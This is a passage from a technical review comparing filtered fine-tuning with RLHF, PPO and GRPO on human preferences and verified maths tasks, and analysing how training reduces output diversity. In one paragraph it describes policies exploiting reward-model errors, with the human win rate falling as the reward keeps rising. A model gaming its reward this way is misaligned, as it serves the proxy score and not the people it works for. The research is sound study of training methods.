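With human feedback, PPO beat binary FeedME by 17 points. Expert iteration scored 8 points above binary FeedME and 9 below PPO. Expert iteration and binary FeedME use the same supervised loss, so the 8-point gap comes from other differences, such as the reward model and the extra instructions that the reward model made usable. PPO's 9-point lead over expert iteration can't be attributed to the policy gradient alone, because PPO kept sampling from the model as it improved, while expert iteration sampled once.

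Binary FeedME is also a weak version of OpenAI's method, because it keeps the better of two answers even if both are poor. Under the best-of-n formula, choosing the better of two answers moves the target at most 0.19 nats from the starting model, compared with 5.93 nats for the best of 1,024. Weak selection would explain a small gain, but not why people liked binary FeedME's answers less than the starting model's.

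Expert iteration scored 5 points lower than best-of-1024, although it trained on answers selected in the same way. Dubois and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't easily capture the benefit of best-of-n. The rewards for Quark's samples rose during training, but the resulting model was no better than the one it started from. The researchers left Quark and reward conditioning out of the human evaluation because both had done badly in development.

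Some of PPO's lead may be due to its longer answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, best-of-16 answers 570 and PPO answers 637. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated judges favoured longer answers. People preferred the PPO model to ChatGPT, but the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short. In a test without that instruction and with slightly different simulated judges, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons with the reference model, while the PPO model won 44% of its own comparisons with that model.

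The simulated column is good for ranking methods. Across all the systems tested, including some the researchers hadn't trained, its ranking had a 0.98 correlation with the human ranking. It is less useful for predicting how people will judge a particular model. When people judged the PPO model that had learned from simulated preferences, it won 43% of comparisons, about the same as the starting model.

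These results come from one small 2023 model and simple, single-turn instructions. Experiments by Swamy and colleagues in 2025 support the finding that a reward model helps, but both sides of their comparison used DPO, and GPT-4o was the judge.

### Early results with a verifier

Filtered fine-tuning did better than PPO on maths problems. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on GSM8K with expert iteration, PPO and a form of score-conditioned training. In each of two rounds of expert iteration, they sampled 96 solutions per question, kept the distinct correct ones and fine-tuned the original model on them. They started PPO from a model already fine-tuned on the human-written solutions.

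| Training | 7B, accuracy | 13B, accuracy | 7B, pass@96 | 13B, pass@96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| PPO, rewarded for a correct final answer | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |
| PPO, rewarded by a learned predictor of correctness | 46% | 51% | 79% | 83% |
| Score-conditioned, step by step | 45% | 51% | 73% | 83% |

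Expert iteration was the most accurate method throughout. It needed about as many samples as PPO, at most on the order of a million when training began from a pretrained model. Havrilla and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. Pass@96 stopped rising early in training, which suggested that PPO found few solutions beyond those the fine-tuned model could already produce, so its more elaborate updates had few new solutions to learn from. The settings may also have favoured expert iteration, which sampled 96 answers per question at temperature 1.0, while PPO sampled four at a time at 0.7.

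The score-conditioned model learned from steps labelled "good" or "bad" according to how often the best expert-iteration model reached the right answer from that point. When the researchers let it generate its own labels, it often wrote "bad" and then a valid step, so it apparently hadn't learned what the labels meant.

### Filtering with fresh samples and many problems

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with newer models and with GRPO. They drew prompts from a collection of about 860,000 maths problems. In each round, they sampled four answers from the current model for each of 1,024 prompts and checked the final answers with a program. RAFT then trained on only the correct answers, while the policy-gradient methods also used the incorrect ones.

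Each round included more than one gradient step, so later steps used slightly outdated samples. The researchers therefore added a variant, RAFT++, that applies PPO's probability ratio and clipping to the correct answers. They tuned every method and measured average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem on three maths tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
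| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

With Qwen, accuracy rose by 28.7 points with plain RAFT's filtering, 32.5 with RAFT++ and 32.7 with GRPO. The 0.2-point gap between RAFT++ and GRPO is too small to interpret, because the researchers report only one score per method and no variation between runs. GRPO's lead over plain RAFT is larger, at 4.0 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama. Most of that lead disappears when RAFT corrects for slightly old samples, as RAFT++ does, so the wrong answers that RAFT discards could account for only a small part of it. The correction needs clipping, since RAFT with the ratio but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT in a further run with Qwen.

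RAFT++ and GRPO reached similar scores. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but it slowed markedly after about 100 rounds, once its entropy had settled at a low level, and then fell behind GRPO. Its entropy had dropped much more quickly than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues infer that the model had stopped producing varied solutions, so the filter had little new to select, and that the wrong answers in GRPO's updates help to preserve variety.

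The researchers tested the link to entropy by loosening the upper clipping limit from 1.20 to 1.28 times a token's old probability, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise more with each batch. This kept the Llama model's entropy steadier, and RAFT++ did better late in training than with the tighter limit. Low entropy therefore seems to have held RAFT++ back, and a developer can counteract it without using wrong answers. Training on wrong answers alone tests more directly what those answers contribute.

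### Prompts with only wrong answers

Plain REINFORCE used the same wrong answers as GRPO but did worse than GRPO with both models and worse than RAFT with Llama. To find out why, the researchers modified REINFORCE one step at a time on the Llama model. Dropping every prompt whose four answers were all wrong improved training reward the most. Dropping prompts with four correct answers helped little, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation added almost nothing.

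Small groups often contain only wrong answers. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will get every answer wrong in 41% of groups of four. REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 still updates the model on such groups, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that these updates are noisy and misleading. GRPO and filtering both skip these groups. They conclude that GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes mainly from discarding prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong.

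One of their variants doesn't fit this conclusion. It subtracts each prompt's average reward, which also gives every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, but it didn't improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. Removing all-wrong prompts clearly helped REINFORCE in this experiment, but it may not fully explain GRPO's lead.

Carrino and colleagues also tested RAFT in their study of GRPO's components, using eight answers per problem. It averaged 36.0% on the five English maths tests with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 19.0% with Llama 3.2 1B, both a little over a percentage point below GRPO. With the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accuracy fell from 19.8% before training to 8.7%, and the model's answers shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps.

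They blame the lack of negative feedback, but the reward is another possible explanation. It included 0.1 points for correct formatting, and RAFT keeps the highest-scoring of eight answers even when all are wrong. RAFT may therefore have trained the small model to imitate well-formatted wrong answers on problems it couldn't solve. Xiong and colleagues gave no format bonus and filtered out wrong answers.

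### Filtering from a single draw

The two methods were much further apart in Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, a study from October 2026 with at most 100 training problems. Each problem gives a range of integers, applies several filters and transformations, and asks for a result such as a count or a median. A program checks the answer. Chaudhry sorted the problems by how often the untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved them in eight attempts, and made three training sets:

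- Easy: 100 problems that the model solved at least six times.
- Mixed: about equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems, where "hard" means at most one success.
- Curated: the 73 mixed problems with at least one success and one failure.

For filtered fine-tuning, the untrained model answered each problem 192 times, and Chaudhry trained it on all the distinct correct answers. GRPO ran for 300 steps, sampling eight answers to each of eight problems per step. Both methods used 19,200 samples on the easy and mixed sets. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of epochs for filtered fine-tuning on each set, but did not tune GRPO, using one recipe taken largely from an earlier study. Chaudhry registered the main hypotheses and the criterion for success before training began.

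The table gives percentages. Each is an average over three runs, except those for the untrained model and the two control rewards. The first column is accuracy on 300 test problems when the model always picks the most probable token. The second is the average accuracy of randomly sampled answers. Pass@64 covers the first 100 test problems.

| Training | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Pass@64 |
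|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 42.5 | 98.0 |
| Filtering, easy | 65.9 | 53.5 | 94.0 |
| Filtering, mixed | 69.6 | 54.4 | 96.3 |
| Filtering, curated | 66.9 | 51.2 | 95.3 |
| Filtering, curated, three rounds | 70.1 | 58.5 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3 | 70.1 | 95.7 |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.3 |
| GRPO, curated | 77.8 | 76.3 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, mixed, rewarded only for format | 63.7 | 60.3 | 94.0 |
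| GRPO, mixed, random reward | 47.7 | 33.6 | 91.0 |

GRPO scored higher than filtering on the first measure, by 8.4 points on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the curated set. All three 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. A single round of filtering barely changed this measure, so GRPO's lead is about as large as its total improvement over the untrained model. Filtering improved sampled answers, but training that rewarded only format improved them more, so filtering may mainly have taught the model to finish with a clearly stated answer.

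Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the three single-round filtered models solved between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models solved between 41% and 58%.

GRPO made the model solve problems more reliably but did not increase pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. The untrained model already solved 98 of the 100 problems by this measure, so pass@64 could have risen by only two points. The result is therefore limited evidence about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve new problems.

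Chaudhry expected the curated set to recover most of GRPO's advantage, reasoning that GRPO benefits mainly from ignoring problems with uniform results. Curation didn't help. The filtered model scored 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the mixed one, which is not much more than the 2.3 points that scores could change when the same model ran on another machine. GRPO did about equally well with both sets, probably because it already ignores uninformative groups. With the mixed set, the share of these groups grew from about 27% early in training to between 61% and 70% at the end.

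Three rounds of filtering, with new samples from the latest model in the second and third, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. This may overstate the benefit of fresh samples, since the three-round version also trained for more steps and on more answers.

### Limits of the 2026 result

The evidence comes from one synthetic task and one base model, trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable parameters and keeps the original ones fixed. Chaudhry also tested the trained models on GSM8K without further training, and the differences there were much smaller. Filtering scored 90.9% to 91.9%, and GRPO scored 92.7% to 93.3%. Training that rewarded only format reached 93.2%, so GRPO's gain on GSM8K probably had little to do with better reasoning.

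Answers that reached the 4,352-token limit counted as wrong. GRPO models wrote longer answers and hit the limit more often, which lowered their scores. Even if every truncated answer from filtering had been right and every one from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of harder problems, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers were cut off, too many to draw a conclusion. The comparisons on the easy and mixed sets and the three-round test were also not in the registered plan, and Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results.

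The filtered training sets contained few solutions to hard problems. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 in the mixed set but accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers, or 7.5%. Five problems had no correct answers, even after 192 attempts. Limiting the number of answers kept per problem, as ReST-EM does, would have raised the share of hard problems. As Chaudhry acknowledges, this might have narrowed the gap, because GRPO gained most on hard problems.

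### Why the two studies disagree

The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible because "filtering" meant a different procedure in each. Xiong's group drew new samples every round, while Chaudhry's main version used one set of samples from the untrained model and trained on it for four or eight epochs. Fresh samples also mattered in *RL's Razor*, where filtering with resampling at every step behaved much like GRPO.

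The supply of problems differed just as much. In 100 rounds, Xiong and colleagues used about 102,000 prompts, an eighth of their collection, so no problem had to be repeated. Chaudhry's models trained on the same problems repeatedly. GRPO trained on new answers each time, whereas filtering reused the same texts, which encourages memorisation.

Resampling also affects how much weight hard problems get in training. Both studies pooled the correct answers, which gives hard problems less weight than GRPO does. When the filtering method resamples answers each round, a problem's share of the training set grows as the model gets better at it. If the success rate on one problem rises from 5% to 50%, that problem supplies ten times as many correct answers in the next round. When answers are sampled only once, the problem's share is fixed by the model's success rate before training.

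These differences could explain the disagreement, but no experiment has separated their effects. Chaudhry didn't test filtering that resamples at every step or limits the answers per problem. Resampling doesn't always close the gap either. In Samineni and colleagues' experiments on Countdown, training on correct answers alone did much worse than GRPO with one model and better with another.

### Samples, tokens and computing time

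| Comparison | Held equal | Left unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | Starting model, reward model | Samples per reply (64 and 1), training |
| Dubois and colleagues | Starting model, human comparisons | Samples, tokens, computing time |
| Havrilla and colleagues | Questions, roughly the total number of samples | Samples per question, temperature, model trained |
| Xiong and colleagues | Problem collection, samples per round | Tokens, since RAFT drops wrong answers |
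| Chaudhry, easy and mixed | Problems, 19,200 samples | Tokens, steps, computing time |
| Chaudhry, curated | Problems | Samples (14,016 and 19,200), tokens, steps, computing time |

In Chaudhry's study, the easy set gives the clearest evidence that GRPO's lead doesn't come from more training tokens or compute. GRPO scored 8.4 points higher than filtering on that set, although it trained on 12.4 million tokens and filtering on 47.2 million. GRPO also used fewer GPU-hours, at 15.5 including sampling, compared with 21.3 for filtering without its initial sampling. On the mixed set, GRPO used more of both, with 23.0 million tokens and 27.1 GPU-hours, compared with 15.9 million and 7.0 for filtering. A developer with a fixed amount of compute might therefore reach a different conclusion on that set, since the extra GPU-hours could have gone to more rounds of filtering.

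### Applying verifier results to RLHF

The near-tie between RAFT++ and GRPO doesn't imply that FeedME would match RLHF, because filtering keeps all the information in a verifier's score but loses much of the information in a human rating. The finding about all-wrong prompts doesn't directly apply to RLHF either, because a reward model rarely gives several answers exactly the same score.

GRPO's larger gains in Chaudhry's study also don't show that RLHF would produce answers people like better. With a reliable verifier, a higher score on new problems means more correct answers. A reward model can be wrong, so a method that raises its score more effectively may also exploit its errors more. When Dubois and colleagues trained on human preferences, the win rate rose with the reward up to a point, then fell as the reward kept rising. RLHF uses a KL penalty partly to limit this problem, but Chaudhry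 ran GRPO without one.

For a conclusive comparison in RLHF, researchers would have to test PPO against filtering that repeatedly draws new samples, use the same reward model and number of samples for both, and have people judge the answers. The top-band version of Quark in AlpacaFarm came closest to this test, but human judges did not compare it with PPO.

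## Loss of diversity

Training that raises a model's average score can also make its answers more alike. This hurts anyone who wants several different drafts, or who samples many answers and picks the best. It also limits later training, which can reinforce only the answers a model still produces. Researchers often call this loss "mode collapse", a term from earlier work on image-generating networks. However, they use the term for at least four different changes.

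### Four meanings of mode collapse

| Meaning | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Lower token entropy | How evenly the model spreads probability over the next token |
| Similar answers to one prompt | How much repeated answers to the same prompt differ |
| Similar answers across prompts | How much answers to different prompts differ in wording, style or plot |
| Lower pass@k | How many problems the model solves at least once in k attempts |

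A model can show one of these changes without the others. For example, a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but a different answer to each prompt, lacks diversity only within prompts. If all of a model's stories end at a wedding, their wording may still vary, so its token entropy can stay high.

Entropy can also fall without any loss of good answers. In the four-answer example, removing A and B lowers the entropy from 1.14 to 0.56 nats, although both top-scoring answers remain. Total entropy also doesn't distinguish variety among right answers from variety among wrong ones. In *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) compare two imaginary models that are each right half the time. The first gives its two correct solutions probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01 and its two wrong answers 0.25 each. The second gives its correct solutions 0.25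 each and its wrong answers 0.49 and 0.01. Their entropies are equal, but in ten attempts the first model has a 10% chance of producing its rarer correct solution, while the second has a 94% chance of producing any given correct solution. Pass@k doesn't distinguish these models either, because it counts only whether some attempt succeeds.

### Janus's observations of text-davinci-002

The researcher Janus, then at the company Conjecture, popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models in the 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, in which Janus mistook text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, saying that there was no one answer, and it assigned many of the tokens probabilities above 99%. The older model davinci, which had only been pretrained, gave varied replies.

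Janus also asked both models for random whole numbers between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 clearly favoured one number, usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70% depending on the prompt. When continuing a story about a lawyer hired by an AI system, text-davinci-002 repeatedly had the narrator walk out early. Janus doubted that OpenAI's training data contained anything like this story, so the loss of diversity seemed to have spread to unfamiliar prompts.

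Raising the temperature didn't restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense before they departed from the usual template. Janus also edited answers halfway through and let the model continue. The model often adapted to the edit for a sentence or two, then returned to the same ending word for word. Other prompts produced varied text, though. When the prompt imitated a Python programming session, text-davinci-002 chose numbers more evenly than davinci.

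These observations still hold after the correction about the training method. They show low token entropy and similar answers to one prompt in a model whose last training step was supervised. They don't show whether FeedME's selection caused the narrowness or only copied it. Janus also chose striking examples, so the observations don't establish how common the behaviour was.

The same post describes a clearer case of similar answers across prompts, this one from reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told Janus about a model that researchers there had accidentally trained too hard on a score for positive sentiment. Every story it continued ended up at a wedding party. In at least one, the model broke off the plot and started a new story about a wedding. The anecdote is second-hand, and the researchers had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset.

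### What the comparison with text-davinci-003 could separate

In March 2023, a follow-up from Conjecture compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained by RLHF, and with code-davinci-002, the pretrained model behind both. It measured the entropy of each model's number choices on four prompts. Text-davinci-003 didn't share text-davinci-002's preference for 97 on Janus's original prompt. Across the four prompts, the pretrained model didn't consistently have higher entropy than the other two.

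The follow-up also gave the lawyer story to davinci, and somebody left in six of ten continuations. That ending was therefore not unique to fine-tuned models, although the test used a temperature of 0.3, which makes repeated endings more likely.

This evidence counts against a simple rule that RLHF narrows outputs and supervised training doesn't. But it covers mainly the first meaning of mode collapse, measured on a single token. The entropies were also estimates with wide margins of error, because OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the most likely tokens. One reader who had written poetry with both models objected that text-davinci-003's poems were far more alike than text-davinci-002's. This was one person's impression, but it can't be ruled out from the entropy of a single token.

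The comparison also couldn't isolate the effect of the training method. The follow-up suggested that RLHF's KL penalty might have preserved text-davinci-003's variety, but OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data, and outsiders couldn't retrain either one to find out which difference mattered.

### Supervised training, best-of-n and RLHF on summaries

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compares three systems in a controlled test. The first is the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The second is that fine-tuned model after further training with PPO against a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The third uses the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the first system.

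When each model summarized each of 500 posts 16 times, PPO's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the supervised model's, both in their word sequences and in meaning, as judged by a network that compares sentences. A third measure, which counts contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference.

Across prompts, PPO's summaries were only slightly more alike than the supervised model's. Best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied as the supervised model's on the first two measures, so the reward model alone doesn't explain why PPO's summaries were less varied across prompts. The published comparison of answers to the same prompt covers only PPO and supervised training, so it doesn't show whether best-of-16 selection also makes those answers less varied.

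A stronger KL penalty reduced PPO's variety within prompts still further, along with quality, even though it should have kept PPO closer to the varied supervised model. Early trials on general instructions showed no meaningful differences in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, don't work well on long answers.

The supervised model had learned from human summaries that weren't selected by score, so the experiment compares RLHF with the model it started from and doesn't test filtered fine-tuning. The experiment is also dated, since it used a 2023 model. Most later evidence comes from reasoning models and verifiers, and later theory explains more precisely how diversity is lost.

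### Two equally good answers

The four-answer example separates three possible causes. C and D both score 7, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, a ratio of 3 to 1. Because their scores are equal, any change in the ratio must come from the training procedure.

Exact filtering preserves the ratio of C to D, with 0.75 for C and 0.25 for D. Further rounds change nothing because they keep every answer. The optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty also preserves this ratio.

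Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead describe this result as a bias that reduces diversity. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, they prove that each correct answer's gain in probability is proportional to its starting probability. Under complete filtering, C gains 0.60 and D gains 0.20, but both become five times as likely, so D is easier to find than before.

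A plain gradient step on the model's logits does widen the ratio of C's probability to D's. For equally good answers, REINFORCE's expected gradient on each logit is proportional to the answer's probability, so it is 0.12 for C and 0.04 for D when only 7s count. The log of the ratio equals the difference between the two logits, so a step of size η increases the log ratio by 0.08η. With η = 1, the ratio rises from 3 to 3.25. This larger gap makes the next two gradients more unequal.

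The long-run result follows from the same proportion. The exponentials of the two logits, c and d, start at 0.15 and 0.05. In small steps, the logits change in the proportion c to d, which keeps 1/d − 1/c constant at 20 − 6.67 = 13.33. Therefore d cannot exceed 1/13.33 = 0.075, however large c becomes. The table shows the probabilities along the way.

| Total probability of C and D | C | D | Ratio |
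|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.07 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.04 | 23 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 112 |

D's probability rises at first and then falls below its starting value, although D is just as good as C. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for updates from random samples. With small enough steps and no KL penalty, both REINFORCE and GRPO eventually put all the probability on one answer.

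Filtered fine-tuning follows the same path if the developer draws new samples after every step, but not if training continues on a fixed set of kept answers. Suppose C has reached a probability of 0.80 and D 0.10. Training on a set that contains them at 3 to 1 lowers C's logit by 0.05 and raises D's by 0.15. REINFORCE on fresh samples still raises both, and raises C's eight times as much as D's. Stopping a round of filtering early can therefore leave the ratio of C to D too high, whereas training to completion corrects it.

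Maximising reward doesn't necessarily widen the ratio. Jin and colleagues show that an update that multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its advantage leaves the odds between equally scored answers unchanged. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back towards 3 to 1 if training runs long enough to reach the optimum.

### Losing an answer by chance

Small samples can also make the model lose D. A batch of eight answers from the starting model is missing D 66% of the time, but missing C only 27% of the time. Gai and colleagues prove more generally that if only sampled answers can earn a reward, the more likely of two correct answers is at least as likely as the other to gain probability.

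Repeated filtering can eliminate a correct answer by chance. Suppose that every round keeps eight correct answers and trains the model to match their proportions exactly. If C and D start at a ratio of 3 to 1, the first set has a 10% chance of containing no D, in which case D can't return. D's share stays at 25% on average, but it varies at random from round to round until only one answer is left, which is C three times out of four. The chance that two sampled answers differ falls from 37.5% to about 10% after ten rounds. If each round kept 1,000 answers, it would still be about 37%.

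Policy-gradient training takes small steps, so one unlucky batch doesn't erase D. But an update that raises C's logit lowers D's probability, since the probabilities must sum to one. In a simulation with three correct tokens, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO kept the total probability of correct tokens high while concentrating it on one of them. The model almost never sampled the other two, so their probabilities couldn't recover.

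| Procedure | What happens to C and D |
|---|---|
| Filtering with unlimited samples, trained to completion | The ratio stays at 3 to 1 |
| RLHF with a KL penalty, at its optimum | The ratio stays at 3 to 1 |
| Small gradient steps on fresh samples, with no KL penalty | The ratio keeps growing |
| Many rounds of filtering with few samples | The ratio varies at random until one answer is left |

Real models share parameters across prompts, so a loss of diversity on one problem can spread to others. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) tested this in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* by counting the distinct final answers a model gave during GRPO training on maths problems, with a verifier scoring the answers. On problems the model had never solved, it gave fewer distinct answers than the untrained model did in the same number of attempts. The reward contributed no gradient on those problems,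 so the drop in diversity must have come mainly from updates on other problems.

### Pass@k in reasoning models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers. They tested the models on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one when given 128 attempts at each.

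With enough attempts, a model can also reach a correct final answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved. The original and trained models each solved 25 of these problems. The original model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24, and the trained model did so for 23. Programming tests, which are hard to pass by guessing, showed the same crossover.

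They concluded that reinforcement learning made models find existing solutions more reliably but didn't give them new reasoning abilities, whereas distillation from a stronger model could. The measurements support the claim about reliability better than the claim about new abilities. A drop in total pass@k shows that a model lost more problems than it gained, but it may still have gained some. Chaudhry's pass@64 results don't show whether it did, because they left almost no room for a gain.

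### Training on only correct or only wrong answers

Yue's comparison doesn't show which part of the update reduces pass@k. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested two parts of the update separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths, with eight fresh answers per problem checked by a verifier. One version used only the correct answers and raised their probability, which makes it filtered fine-tuning with frequent resampling. The other used only the wrong answers and lowered their probability.

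Training only on correct answers raised pass@1, but the model did worse than the base model when given more than eight attempts. Training only on wrong answers raised pass@1 to a level comparable with PPO and GRPO, and pass@256 stayed near the base model's level or rose. PPO and GRPO generally ended below the base model at 256 attempts. Entropy dropped fast with correct answers only, fell gradually with PPO and GRPO, and hardly changed with wrong answers only.

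The version closest to score-guided fine-tuning therefore lost the most diversity, which is the opposite of what the usual account of RLHF suggests. This result is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' finding that entropy fell faster with filtering than with GRPO.

A second model, Qwen3-4B, can write long reasoning before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode switched off. Training on wrong answers brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO brought it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% it scores with the mode on. Training on correct answers made the model worse.

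In expectation, training on correct answers and training on wrong answers move the probabilities for a single prompt in the same direction, so the contrast must come from small samples, shared parameters or differences between prompts. The example with C and D suggests one mechanism. If a batch contains C but not D, training on correct answers raises C and lowers D. Training on wrong answers lowers A or B and raises both C and D, whichever correct answer was sampled. Training on wrong answers also stops changing the model once it stops making mistakes, while training on correct answers keeps raising whichever ones it samples. This explanation fits the results but isn't proven.

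### Expert iteration and reinforcement learning on proofs

Filtering doesn't always reduce variety more than reinforcement learning does. For *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. After two rounds of expert iteration, they gave one version of the model a third round, sampling four versions of each proof and training on the shortest valid one if it was at least 20% shorter. They trained the other version with reinforcement learning, using a form of GRPO without a KL penalty and rewarding the model for how much it shortened a valid proof.

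The table shows the average reduction in length for one attempt and for the best of 32. The miniF2F proofs are relatively short, and those from PutnamBench are about four times as long.

| Training | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Third round of expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
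| Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Reinforcement learning did much better than expert iteration with one attempt, but expert iteration did better with 32. On PutnamBench, reinforcement learning lowered the 32-attempt result below its starting level. On miniF2F, the difference at 32 attempts was small, with the shortest proofs averaging 153 and 152 tokens for the two models. These figures measure proof length rather than pass@k, and Gu and colleagues didn't give the two methods equal computation.

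Expert iteration here trained on each batch for longer and took fewer steps away from its starting point, while Zhu's filtered version resampled continually. This could explain why filtering preserved variety in one study and destroyed it in the other, but the studies also differ in task, score and model.

### Training past the point of benefit

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that much of the loss of diversity comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its success rate is probably around 1/8. At that rate, the probability of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem therefore can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on a few solutions.

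Such problems are slightly less safe than the argument implies. A model with a success rate of only 1% on a problem has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement. For most problems solved at least once, however, that room is tiny.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with a verifier for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two sets of difficult problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%.

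They also followed the problems that the untrained model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on the difficult tests. This is evidence against the stronger conclusion of Yue's group, although it comes from 7-billion-parameter models and one training set.

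It also seems to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' finding that dropping problems with only wrong answers helped REINFORCE most. They measured training reward, which is close to pass@1, whereas Chen and colleagues measured success over 256 attempts. Updates on unsolved problems may well slow gains in training reward but improve success over many attempts.

### Remedies and their cost

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy. Chen's group tested it on Weighted-REINFORCE, a method from Zhu's group that reduces the weight of correct answers relative to wrong ones. Chen's group also tried skipping problems that the model usually solves. Their own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, uses the number of successes on a problem to estimate how much that problem could still add to pass@k, and weights or skips its updates accordingly.

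| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | MinervaMath, pass@1 | MinervaMath, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| The same, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| The same, skipping problems solved at least 6 times in 8 | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
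| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Ordinary REINFORCE had a pass@256 of only 68.7% and 72.4% on these tests, so reducing the weight of correct answers already helped. The other remedies recovered most or all of the remaining loss but lowered pass@1 by about 1 to 4 points. A developer whose users see only one answer might reasonably decide against them.

Rewarding entropy directly is less reliable because it also encourages variety among wrong answers. Gai's group found that an entropy bonus helped on Countdown, where problems have many solutions, but hurt on MATH. An entropy penalty had the opposite effects. In an extreme case, Jin and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B on puzzles that ask for combinations of coins with a given total value, and it was right 98.4% of the time after GRPO but 0.02% after GRPO with an entropy bonus.

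More selective methods encourage variety only among correct answers. Gai's differential smoothing subtracts γ log π₀(y | x) from the reward of a correct answer, so unlikely correct solutions receive a larger reward. With a KL penalty of weight β, the C-to-D ratio at the optimum is 3^(1 − γ/β) instead of 3. The ratio is 1.7 if γ is half of β, and C and D are equally likely if γ equals β. In the group's experiments, the method improved both pass@1 and pass@k, by up to 6.7% on the AIME 2024 competition.

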